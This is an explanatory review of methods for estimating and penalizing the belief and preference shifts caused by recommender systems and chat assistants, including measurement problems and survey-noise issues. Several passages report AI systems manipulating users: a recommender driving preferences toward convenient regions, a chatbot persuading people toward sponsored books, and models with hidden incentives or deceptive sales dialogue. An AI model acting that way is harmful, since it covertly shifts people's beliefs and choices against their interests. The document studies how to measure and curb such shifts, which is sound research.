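# Estimating and Penalizing the Belief and Preference Shifts That Chat Assistants Cause

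## How are a recommender's effects on preferences estimated and penalized?

An AI system that talks with people or picks what they read and watch can change what they believe and want. The induced shift is the part of that change that would not have happened without the system. Researchers want to predict induced shifts before a system goes into use, and to train systems that cause fewer unwanted ones. One proposal for doing both comes from work on recommender systems, the software that selects videos, posts or products for each user. A newer question is whether it carries over to chat assistants, which hold open-ended conversations instead of choosing from a catalogue.

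### Basic concepts

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its output. A recommender outputs a slate, which is a short list of items. For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model and the output is a reply. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, such as minutes watched on a video platform. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make actions with high rewards more likely. The algorithm can count only the reward of the next step, which makes the policy "myopic", or the rewards over many steps.

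In fine-tuning from human feedback, people rate or compare a language model's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

A belief is how confident a person is that a statement is true, for example that a new tax would raise rents. A preference is how much a person values one option or outcome over another, for example low rents over low taxes. The literature on recommenders often conflates the two. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that "preference" sometimes covers beliefs about the world, moods and psychometric traits as well as an ordering over options. They also distinguish stated preferences, which people report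 when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices. The recommender method described below uses only revealed preferences.

### Why training can favour changing the user

A recommender trained for long-run engagement can raise its reward by finding items that suit the user or by changing the user's preferences so that the available items suit them better. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly click more. An engagement reward does not distinguish between finding better items and changing preferences, so a policy that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still be rewarded if the user kept clicking.

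In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers estimate a recommender's effects on users' preferences before deployment, evaluate those effects, and possibly train against them. Earlier researchers had analysed fixed datasets, intervened on real users, or simulated users with hand-written rules for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues also simulated users, but replaced the hand-written rules with a model learned from logs of what a platform showed people and what they picked.

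### From logged clicks to predicted preferences

The method puts users and items in one space. At time $t$ a user's preferences are a vector $u_t$, and each item is a vector $x$ with the same number of dimensions. The engagement that the user gets from the chosen item is the product of the two:

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

Engagement is high when an item points the same way as the user's preferences, zero when it is at right angles to them, and negative when it points the opposite way.

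Logs contain choices and no preferences, so the method needs a choice model, an assumed rule linking preferences to the item the user picks. Carroll and colleagues used a standard one from economics, the conditional logit, in which

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^{\top} u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items of type $x$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user follows their preferences. If two equally common items have vectors of length 1, one aligned with the user's preferences and one at right angles to them, the user picks the aligned item about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as often at $\beta = 4$. Users with a high $\beta$ are easier to satisfy because their choices are more predictable.

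The method assumes this rule. The paper argues that some such assumption is close to necessary, because without further restrictions it is too hard to learn from choices alone both how preferences change and how they produce choices. Even with the rule, different preferences can imply the same choices. The paper reports that this ambiguity was not a problem in its experiments, which used a simple two-dimensional space.

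The shift estimator is a transformer, a kind of neural network suited to sequences. It takes the slates and choices up to time $t$ and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, $u_{t+1}$. The choice model turns that distribution, together with the next slate, into a prediction of the next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

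Training compares the predicted choice with the choice in the log and adjusts the network. The network never receives a true preference as a target, so it has to produce preferences that would explain the choices. To do this well over many steps, it has to learn how slates change preferences.

Once trained, the estimator can simulate users under a policy that no one has deployed. The new policy produces a slate, the estimator simulates the user's choice, and the simulation adds both to the history. Repeating this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of how preferences would change. The forecast depends on the network generalizing to histories that the old policies never produced, which is more plausible if the logs come from many different policies.

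If an earlier policy has already changed a user's preferences, simulating forward from today cannot show what they would have been without that policy. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two more networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the other simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. The penalty needs this reconstruction because it compares each user with the same user under other circumstances.

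### Two baselines and a penalized objective

To judge whether a predicted shift is bad, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust and treat large departures from them as suspect. This way they avoid defining bad shifts. A safe shift provides the baseline, the user state they compare with the state after the interaction.

The cruder baseline is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, so every change counts as a departure. The other is the path that preferences would take under a random recommender, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, called "natural preference shifts". Ideally, this baseline would come from a user who could see all content and had full control over how their own tastes developed. No data on such a person exist, so random slates serve as an approximation that at least removes the influence of the policy's own selection.

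The distance between the actual path and a safe one is a difference in engagement:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

$D$ measures how much less the user would have valued the items they chose under policy $\pi$ if they had held the safe preferences. If a policy shifts a user's taste from nature films to car chases and then serves car chases, engagement is high, but $D$ is also large because the user would have got little from those films with their earlier preferences.

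Training then maximizes engagement minus a shift penalty for each baseline, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Because $D$ is itself built from engagement, the expression simplifies. Substituting the definition and dividing by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$ (assuming that this is positive) leaves

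$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} + w_1\, x_t^{\top} u_0 + w_2\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}} \,\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item chosen under $\pi$, the middle term is the engagement that the initial preferences would assign to that item, the last term does the same for the random-recommender preferences, and $w_1 = \nu_1/(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$, with $w_2$ defined likewise. So the penalized policy has to please three versions of the user at once: the current one, the original one, and the one who would have emerged from random slates. The experiments gave all three equal weight, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$ in the first form.

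Because a list of safe shifts is never complete, this cautious approach will also penalize harmless and welcome changes. The researchers who proposed it acknowledge this, and add that a system trained only to match initial preferences would act to keep people from changing. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because some users like how content changes them, and a random recommender provides no information about that. Other baselines are possible, but each has its own difficulties.

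### The experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested all of this on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences, so they could not have checked their estimates on real people. Every number below therefore describes behaviour that the researchers programmed.

The researchers represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. Users started with preferences clustered around 130°. At each step they drifted towards more "convenient" preferences, meaning ones better served by the content they expected to see. They expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. The researchers also made users most predictable around two points, with $\beta = 1$ at 80° and $\beta = 4$ at 270°, so that a policy could collect more engagement by moving people to 270°.

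The estimator was trained on 7,500 simulated trajectories of 10 steps each and validated on another 2,500. In validation it performed nearly as well as an "oracle", a calculation with full access to the true rules of preference change. It stayed accurate when the choice model was moderately wrong, but larger errors in the choice model made it worse. A wrong choice model also made predictions of choices worse, which a real platform can observe. Estimates of what a user would have preferred under a different policy were somewhat less accurate.

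The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train recommenders with and without the penalty. They trained the policies either on the true simulated users or on the learned user model, as a real company might have to. The table gives total scores per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. Each choice adds between −1 and 1 to a score. All columns except the last use the true rules of preference change.

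| Policy | Engagement, current preferences | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, random-recommender preferences | Sum | Sum as the learned model estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on true users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
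| Penalized, trained on learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The unpenalized policy scored 7.49 on engagement, but the items users chose scored about zero (−0.08) when judged by the users' own initial preferences, and below zero when judged by the preferences they would have developed under random slates. Plots of the simulated population show that the policy drew users away from their initial preferences and bunched them in one region of the circle. A myopic policy without a penalty did this to a lesser degree, scoring 5.71 on engagement and 9.69 on the sum.

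With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the sum rose to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 percent, which few commercial platforms would consider small. (For the policies trained on the learned model, it is about 14 percent.) The penalized policy was trained to maximize the sum, so the increase shows that the optimization worked but does not independently show that users were better off. The plots help somewhat, since simulated preferences visibly stayed closer to both baselines under the penalty.

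The measure $D$ can be negative, so it is not a true distance. In the table, the penalized policy trained on true users has a $D$ from initial preferences of 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. This policy served items that suited the users' initial preferences better than their current ones, and the objective rewarded it for doing so.

The most important result for practical use is the 15.52 in the last row. A penalized policy trained entirely on the learned user model got this score, nearly matching one trained on the true users. The corresponding unpenalized policy scored 3.36, so the penalty still worked despite errors in the estimator.

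They did distort the evaluation. The learned model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized policy trained on it, more than double the true 3.36. Its estimate for that policy on the random-recommender measure had the wrong sign (1.48 against a true −1.83). For the penalized policy, its estimate was close (15.15 against a true 15.52). A designer who had only the learned model would have ranked the two policies correctly but badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one. One likely reason is that the logs came largely from random or near-random slates, so the estimator had the most data on users whom no policy had pushed very far. A commercial platform's logs would probably be skewed the other way.

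The paper lists further limits. Real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, through beliefs about the world as well as expectations about content, and capturing this could take far more data, of more varied kinds. Policies may have less incentive to manipulate in real settings than in this one. Designing a choice model for real people is hard, and predicting behaviour alone would avoid the problem but would no longer estimate preferences separately. Finally, the method treats whatever drives a person's next click as a preference, and this may have little to do with what they want over the long run.

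### Evidence from real users

No published study appears to have run the full method, estimator and penalty together, on real users. One obstacle is access, because the recommenders of almost all popular platforms are proprietary (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023). Later work addresses parts of the problem. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) learns preference shifts from logged data, including a dataset on books. However, according to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), it deals mainly with shifts from outside causes and not necessarily with those that recommendations induce. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues from universities and Meta, balances clicks against harm while allowing for users' changing interests. It tests its policies on partly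 synthetic film data.

The studies involving real people measure shifts without predicting or penalizing them. The most relevant is *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), which reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. The experiment followed more than 1,000 users for six months. For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable and randomly split them into three groups: films the site could recommend, films it only asked about, and films it neither recommended nor asked about. They asked users how good they expected unseen films to be, before and after recommendation. When a user had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced the uncertainty and moved the expectation towards the site's predicted rating. The experiment thus measured an induced shift in belief against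 a randomized comparison for the same person, but it concerned beliefs about films and provides little evidence about lasting changes in taste.

Trust in a recommender also seems to affect how much it shifts people's ratings. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw a system's guess about whether they would like a song, then rated the song. A "dislike" guess lowered ratings of the same songs more when the system was usually right than when it was usually wrong. There was no such difference for "like" guesses.

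Evidence on whether recommenders change political attitudes is mixed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, showed nearly 9,000 people a YouTube-like interface across four experiments and found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who already had it had no measurable effect, partly because the algorithm had led users to follow activist accounts, which they kept following after it was switched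 off.

This asymmetry matters for the choice of "initial" preferences. If logging begins after a policy has already changed people, a baseline taken from the start of the log includes that shift, and the penalty will discourage reversing it. The backward-working network in the 2022 method can recover only what can still be inferred from the log.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative policies so far. For six months, 9,386 people used a browser extension that applied one of five algorithms, or none, to re-rank, replace or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Averaged over the five algorithms, hostility between supporters of the two US parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 points in the gap between ratings of one's own party and the other on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose policies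 partly for their expected effect on attitudes and then measured the effect, as the 2022 proposal recommends. But they measured it after deployment, and detecting such a small average effect took thousands of people and six months. An estimator meant to replace such trials would have to be accurate for effects this small, and the simulated results don't show that it could be.

### What the method needs

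Anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere, in conversation for example, has to supply four things:

1. A state space, in which a user's preferences at a given moment have a definite position. In the 2022 experiment this was a circle, and items had positions on it too.
2. A link from state to behaviour. The choice model did this job, and without it the logs would contain clicks and no information about the preferences behind them.
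3. Varied logs. An estimator that has seen people respond to only one policy has little to go on when it simulates another, and the errors in the table were largest for the policies that took users furthest from familiar ground.
4. A baseline. The penalty is a difference between two user states, so somebody has to choose the second one, and that choice decides which changes the training will discourage.

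## What is missing when the system is a chat assistant?

A chat assistant has almost none of the structure that Carroll and colleagues relied on, such as known slates and a ready-made choice model. Conversational recommenders fall in between, because they talk with users about what they want but then offer items from a fixed catalogue.

| | Recommender | Conversational recommender | Chat assistant |
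|---|---|---|---|
| User state | A position in the same space as the items | A profile of tastes in catalogue items | Any belief or preference, with no agreed list |
| System's output | A slate | Questions, and items from the catalogue | Free text |
| User's response | Picks an item | Talks, then accepts or rejects items | Writes anything, or leaves |
| Link from state to response | An assumed choice model | A choice model for the items, none for the talk | None established |
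| Logs | Slates and picks | Dialogues, with items offered and accepted | Dialogues, without reactions to other possible replies |

### From slates to free text

The main difficulty is that a reply can't be split into parts that a model can score one by one, as a slate of recommendations can. One closing sentence, such as a warning that the evidence is weak, can undo the effect of the four paragraphs before it. In the 2022 experiment, Carroll and colleagues simplified the slate further by letting the recommender choose among only six mixes of items. The number of possible replies is a lesser difficulty, since a catalogue of about 7,000 films already allows more than $10^{38}$ ordered lists of ten.

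A click also shows what the user passed over. When someone picks one film out of ten, the choice model uses the nine rejections as well as the pick. A chat user normally gets only one reply. The developer can sample other replies the assistant might have given, but has no data on how this user would have reacted to them.

Some chat logs contain a rejected alternative. *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, one of the two collections that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines, comes from a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. But people can prefer an answer that doesn't change their beliefs, so the rankings don't measure belief shifts. These users also came to test models. The other collection, WildChat, is closer to everyday use because its users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs.

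Chat users choose the topic, so logs from two assistants can differ because different people brought different questions. An estimator could wrongly count that difference as an effect of the assistants. The logged reply also doesn't always match what the user took from it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable discrepancy between the stance of AI replies and the stance participants perceived.

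Users' follow-up messages are often little help. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify the follow-up messages in 10,000 WildChat exchanges. About 82 percent gave no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17 percent gave negative feedback and 1 percent positive. When the researchers read a sample of 200 themselves, about 86 percent of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the reply. If that sample is representative, such requests make up some 70 percent of all follow-up messages. Even the explicit feedback mostly concerns the quality of the reply (the code doesn't run, the summary is too long) and reveals little about what the user now believes. The last reply in a conversation, which may be the one that convinced the user, has no follow-up.

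### What a catalogue still provides

Conversational recommenders show how much of the problem comes from language rather than from losing the catalogue. Research on them often uses ReDial, a set of dialogues in which people discuss films. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) uses a version with a catalogue of 6,924 films and 1,025 test dialogues. The researchers hide the recommendations that users accepted and check whether a model names them among its ten suggestions. Even a loose conversation ends in an item that the user did or did not accept.

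Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a recent system of this kind at Meta. A user can type, say or tap a request, for example for fewer political videos. A language model rewrites the request into a running text profile of the user's interests and dislikes, and the system searches the platform's inventory for posts that fit any new interest. A smaller language model then scores the candidate posts against the profile. Posts below a threshold drop out, and the rest are ranked by

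$$s_{\text{final}} = \alpha\, \hat y_{v \mid S_t} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat y_{u,v}$$

where $\hat y_{v \mid S_t}$ is the score of post $v$ against the profile $S_t$, $\hat y_{u,v}$ is the platform's usual prediction of engagement, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

In a trial lasting several months with adults in the United States and Canada, users of the tested feed dismissed 1.70 percent fewer posts and disliked 2.74 percent fewer than users of the ordinary feed. They could give feedback only through one-tap options that a language model wrote for each post, so the trial provides no evidence about free conversation. The model that scored posts against a profile also missed about a quarter of the matching posts in a set of 1,029 examples labelled by people.

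The recommender takes requests at face value. Someone who asks for fewer political videos presumably wants fewer, and if the system's profile of the user is wrong, the user will dismiss the posts it recommends from the catalogue. Those dismissals are a check on how the system interpreted the user's words. Chat assistants usually lack this check, and people seldom express a changed belief as a request.

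Conversation makes the choice model harder to write even when there is a catalogue. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When participants used ordinary search with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. When they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did, which was not a statistically significant increase. When the researchers kept the same chat interface but told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book.

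A choice model whose only inputs are preferences and the slate can't represent the sales talk, so the whole jump would appear as a change in preferences. But participants could equally have kept their taste in books and come to believe that this book suited it. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, which suggests that the persuaded participants were not merely going along with the chatbot. This result still doesn't distinguish a change in taste from a change in belief about the book.

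### What "OK, that makes sense" can mean

Suppose a user believes a new tax would raise rents. The assistant argues that it would not, and the user writes "OK, that makes sense." The log is the same whether the user now doubts their original belief, is as sure as before and is being polite, or just wants to end the conversation.

Gravano, Hirschberg and Beňuš studied this ambiguity in speech. *Affirmative Cue Words in Task-Oriented Dialogue* describes how speakers use words like "okay" to agree, to show they are still listening, or to start a new topic. They found that these uses differ in how they sound, a cue that is missing from typed messages.

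Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the missing link between belief and utterance. Say that 30 percent of users change their minds after a certain reply, and that 60 percent of those write something like "OK, that makes sense." If only 5 percent of the unpersuaded users write it too, the chance that a user who wrote it has changed their mind is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.84$$

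If unpersuaded users write it just as often out of politeness, the chance is 0.3, the same as before the message. So the message is either strong evidence of a changed belief or no evidence at all, depending on how often unpersuaded users write it, which the log does not record.

This is an identification problem. Different combinations of user state and link produce the same observations, so even unlimited data of this kind could not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version for preferences. An agent's behaviour alone does not determine what it wants and how it plans. For example, an agent that always picks the best option by some standard behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst option by the opposite standard. They also proved that favouring simpler explanations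 does not solve the problem, so separating preferences from planning requires assumptions that observation cannot supply.

The 2022 method made such an assumption when it adopted a choice model. One could write down a similar rule for conversation, in which users are more likely to send messages that fit their beliefs:

$$P(m \mid b, h) \propto P(m \mid h)\, e^{\beta\, a(m,b)}$$

Here $m$ is the user's message, $h$ is the conversation so far, $b$ is the belief, and $a(m,b)$ scores how well the message fits the belief. A language model could supply this score. The weight $\beta$ would be low for polite users and high for blunt ones. It would probably also vary with the assistant, since people may be quicker to agree with a warm, chatty model than with a curt one. If so, an estimator that held $\beta$ fixed would count the added politeness as persuasion.

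In the recommender experiment, a wrong choice model predicted clicks less accurately. With a chat assistant, a model that attributes "OK" to politeness and one that attributes it to persuasion can predict the next message equally well. Later messages may help distinguish the two explanations. A request for help with a letter supporting the tax is better evidence that the user was persuaded than "OK" is, though people also ask for letters that argue positions they don't hold.

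Researchers can ask people directly about their beliefs instead of inferring them from ordinary messages. In one study in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants wrote an imagined social media post before and after talking to a model and rated how likely they would be to share it. They separately rated their belief in the conspiracy theory from 0 to 100. Such ratings are also noisy, but they could provide data for learning how messages relate to beliefs. To collect them, researchers must decide what to ask about.

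### Which beliefs to track

A tracked statement is one on which researchers measure or predict a user's belief to compute a shift. A film recommender's catalogue limits which statements matter, but a conversation can touch on anything, and nobody can ask a user about every belief they hold. Researchers can choose which statements to track in at least five ways.

The simplest method is to use a fixed list, with one or more statements for each topic. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let 1,035 people pick an everyday question, rate a statement the researchers had written for it, talk with a model, and rate the statement again. For a question about whether companies can be trusted with one's data, the statement was "Companies generally act in users' best interests". Everyone who picks a question rates the same statement, so researchers can average shifts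 over many people and compare assistants. But Shen and colleagues knew which beliefs to measure, because they wrote each statement to match an incentive they had hidden in some of the models' instructions. The developer of an ordinary assistant does not know in advance which way it will push people, and a fixed list cannot measure shifts on topics it leaves out.

Statements written for each conversation avoid that last limit. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. A language model condensed each answer into a single statement, which the person rated from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. Participants also checked whether the statement represented their view. In the second experiment, 88 of the 1,017 people who had passed the earlier checks (about 9 percent) said it did not,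 and the researchers excluded them.

The wording of such statements can affect what a shift means. Many of them included the evidence that the person had cited, so someone who gave a lower rating might only have been conceding that this evidence was bad. Costello and colleagues had the model leave the evidence out for one group, and the conversation still had an effect. A larger problem for ordinary chats is that these participants first wrote down a belief and their reasons for it. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter has not stated a belief to summarize, and a statement written at the start cannot cover topics that first come up later in the chat.

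For some tasks, the relevant facts are known and can be coded as true or false. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, simulated a seller who tries to get a buyer to view a house with five features. Language models played both parts, and another model estimated the buyer's belief about each feature after every message from the seller. Comparing those beliefs with the truth distinguishes a correction from a deception, even when both move the buyer by the same amount. Their formal model also assumes a "naïve" listener who takes any stated fact to be true with probability $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. It can therefore specify how messages change beliefs, but only by assuming that the listener trusts whatever they hear. Comparing beliefs with known facts works for houses and product specifications,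 but not for questions without a settled answer or facts that nobody thought to list.

A general inventory is a set of broad questions given to everyone, whatever they talked about. It might measure how much a person values achievement, security or tradition. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* uses an inventory of general conspiracist beliefs before and after the conversation in three of its studies, along with a rating of the specific theory discussed. Broad questions can reveal effects that spread beyond the topic, but they are likely to miss small, specific ones. For example, a conversation about overtime may change a person's plans for the month without changing their answer to "success is important to me".

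Developers of simulated users already describe people with vectors of this sort. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 90-dimensional preference vector for each of many Reddit users and turns it into a written profile. The profile stays fixed during a conversation, while trust, emotion, patience and participation can change. This keeps the simulated person consistent, but a simulator built this way cannot represent a change in the underlying preferences.

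The last option is to learn the representation from data. A network could compress each conversation into a vector that predicts what the user will write next, and researchers could use that vector as the user state. They wouldn't have to choose statements, and the vector could reflect beliefs they never thought of, as long as those beliefs affect what people write. But the vector's dimensions have no labels, so a large movement could mean that the user changed their mind, got tired or changed the subject. Penalizing all movement would discourage the assistant from following the user to a new subject. To find out which directions correspond to beliefs, researchers would have to ask users about particular statements, so they would still need to choose them.

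### A conversation about work

One question Shen and colleagues offered was whether to spend more time on a career to earn more or to improve one's quality of life. They paired it with the statement "Overworking can improve life outcomes". A user might rate this statement 40 out of 100 and then talk with an assistant.

The assistant asks about the user's savings, family and prospects of promotion. It sets out the case for and against longer hours, suggests a trial month with two free evenings a week, and offers to look at the results afterwards. The user had planned to talk to a sister and a former manager, but the assistant's suggestion seems sensible, so they don't. They still think overworking is sometimes worthwhile, and rate the statement 40 again. If anyone had asked them to rate "I can rely on AI advice for important decisions" before and after the conversation, their rating would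 have risen from 30 to 55.

The measured shift in this example is zero, so a penalty based on the tracked statement would also be zero. Shen and colleagues had a statement about AI support, but it belonged to a question about loneliness. Whether the unmeasured change is bad depends on how good the advice was. Either way, the change may affect more of the user's later decisions than a change of opinion about overtime would.

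The other options are not much better. A statement generated from the user's opening question would probably be about work and free time again. There are few true-or-false facts to code, and an inventory of values would help only if it already included attitudes to AI. A learned representation might detect the change if the user began to bring more decisions to the assistant, but by then it would be predicting a habit and could not identify the belief behind that habit.

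Adding a statement about relying on AI to every conversation would fix this case, so a short list of beliefs that any assistant might affect, including beliefs about the assistant itself, seems worth having. But averaging over a longer list can hide a large shift. If a developer averages the shifts in 50 statements, a 25-point change in one of them adds half a point to the average, which is easy to lose among small random changes in the other 49. Giving important statements more weight helps only if the developer knows which ones are important.

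### Why preferences are harder to list

The examples so far have mostly concerned beliefs, which are easier to measure than preferences. A factual belief can be stated in a sentence, and a person can say how confident they are that it is true. Researchers can sometimes check it against the world, too. A preference depends on which options the person is comparing and how much of each is on offer. The user in the example might take a promotion that takes up two evenings a week but refuse one that takes up four. Comparing every pair among ten options requires 45 comparisons, and varying the amounts adds more.

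A recommender can represent a user's preferences as one direction in the item space, which implies a value for every item in the catalogue. Conversational recommenders can also ask users about the catalogue. *When and How to Ask* (2026) distinguishes questions about attributes, such as genre, from questions that present concrete items to compare. Both kinds of question work less well for someone deciding how to live, because the options have no standard description and some of them do not exist until the assistant suggests them. A user who had never considered a four-day week has no earlier preference about it to record.

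A changed choice can also come from a changed belief. Someone who learns that overtime rarely leads to promotion at their firm may cut their hours without valuing free time any more than before. To isolate the preference, researchers would have to ask what the person would choose if overtime did lead to promotion, and many people will find that hard to answer reliably.

Finally, users may not have settled preferences to measure. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that fixed preferences exist, and they cite psychological work arguing that people's actions partly create their preferences. If that is right, asking a user before a conversation to rank work against free time may help form the ranking that the researchers want to measure.

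## How can belief change be measured when stated opinions are noisy?

Experiments on chat assistants usually measure belief change by asking for the same opinion before and after a conversation and taking the difference (pre–post elicitation). But many people would give a different answer the second time even without the conversation.

One simple way to write this down is to treat a stated opinion as a true belief plus an error:

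$$y_0 = b_0 + e_0, \qquad y_1 = b_1 + e_1$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the ratings before and after the conversation, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the beliefs. The errors $e_0$ and $e_1$ cover everything else that moves a rating, such as a careless drag of the slider, a different reading of the question, or a wish to seem open-minded. The measured change is then

$$y_1 - y_0 = (b_1 - b_0) + (e_1 - e_0)$$

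The first bracket is the change in belief, some of which might have happened without the assistant. The second is error. One pair of ratings gives only the sum of the two.

### How unstable survey answers are

Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s with panel surveys, which interview the same people several times. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives two typical examples from a panel of Americans interviewed in January and June 1980. Interviewers asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should provide fewer services. Even with each seven-point scale reduced to three positions plus "unsure", only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. On Russia, 13 percent of all respondents switched sides, which is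 nearly a quarter of those who took a side in both interviews.

Researchers disagree about what causes this instability, and the answer affects what the "true belief" in the equation is. Converse (1964) argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that many people have no meaningful belief on the issue and pick an option almost at random to be polite to the interviewer. For them, $b$ doesn't exist and the rating is all error. Zaller and Feldman point out that he meant this to apply only to very abstract issues. Achen (1975) estimated in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that nearly all of the inconsistency came from vague questions and answer options. On his account, people have fairly stable beliefs that the questions measure badly.

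Zaller and Feldman, who reject both views, think most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A belief would then resemble a collection of reasons, with each answer based on a small sample of them. A conversation could raise a rating either by adding new reasons or by bringing to mind reasons the person already had. The rating right after the conversation would look the same in both cases, though the effect of a reminder would presumably fade sooner.

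Researchers can't separate real change from random error with two interviews, as Zaller and Feldman note, but they can with three or more. Random error lowers the agreement between every pair of interviews by about the same amount. Real change accumulates, so the first and third interviews would agree less than the first and second. According to Zaller and Feldman, panels with three and five interviews suggest that almost all the instability in answers is random.

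These interviews were months apart, whereas people in a chat experiment answer the same question again within minutes. They may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the difference between the two ratings less noisy. But if they repeat it to seem consistent, that could hide a real change.

Researchers can reduce measurement error by asking several questions about the same belief. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured each attitude as the average of three items rated from 0 to 100. If the error in each item has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all three items share, such as those caused by a wish to please the researchers.

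### Errors that push in one direction

The errors discussed so far are random, but others push ratings predictably up or down, and a researcher could easily mistake that shift for an effect of the conversation.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose that true beliefs in a population average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and that ratings add an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, with both normally distributed. People who rate a statement 90 include some whose true belief is lower and whose error happened to be positive. Their average true belief is

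$$50 + \frac{20^2}{20^2 + 10^2} \times (90 - 50) = 82$$

so their second rating will average 82 without any conversation at all. A study that recruited only these people would record a drop of 8 points that nobody caused. The ends of the scale add to the problem. As Achen notes, someone who truly holds the most extreme position can only err towards the middle.

Regression to the mean matters in research on conspiracy theories because researchers recruit people who believe in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had conspiracy believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Some of them would have rated their belief lower later even without that conversation, so the researchers assigned other believers to talk with the model about an unrelated subject. Because regression to the mean affects both groups equally, it can't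 explain a difference between them.

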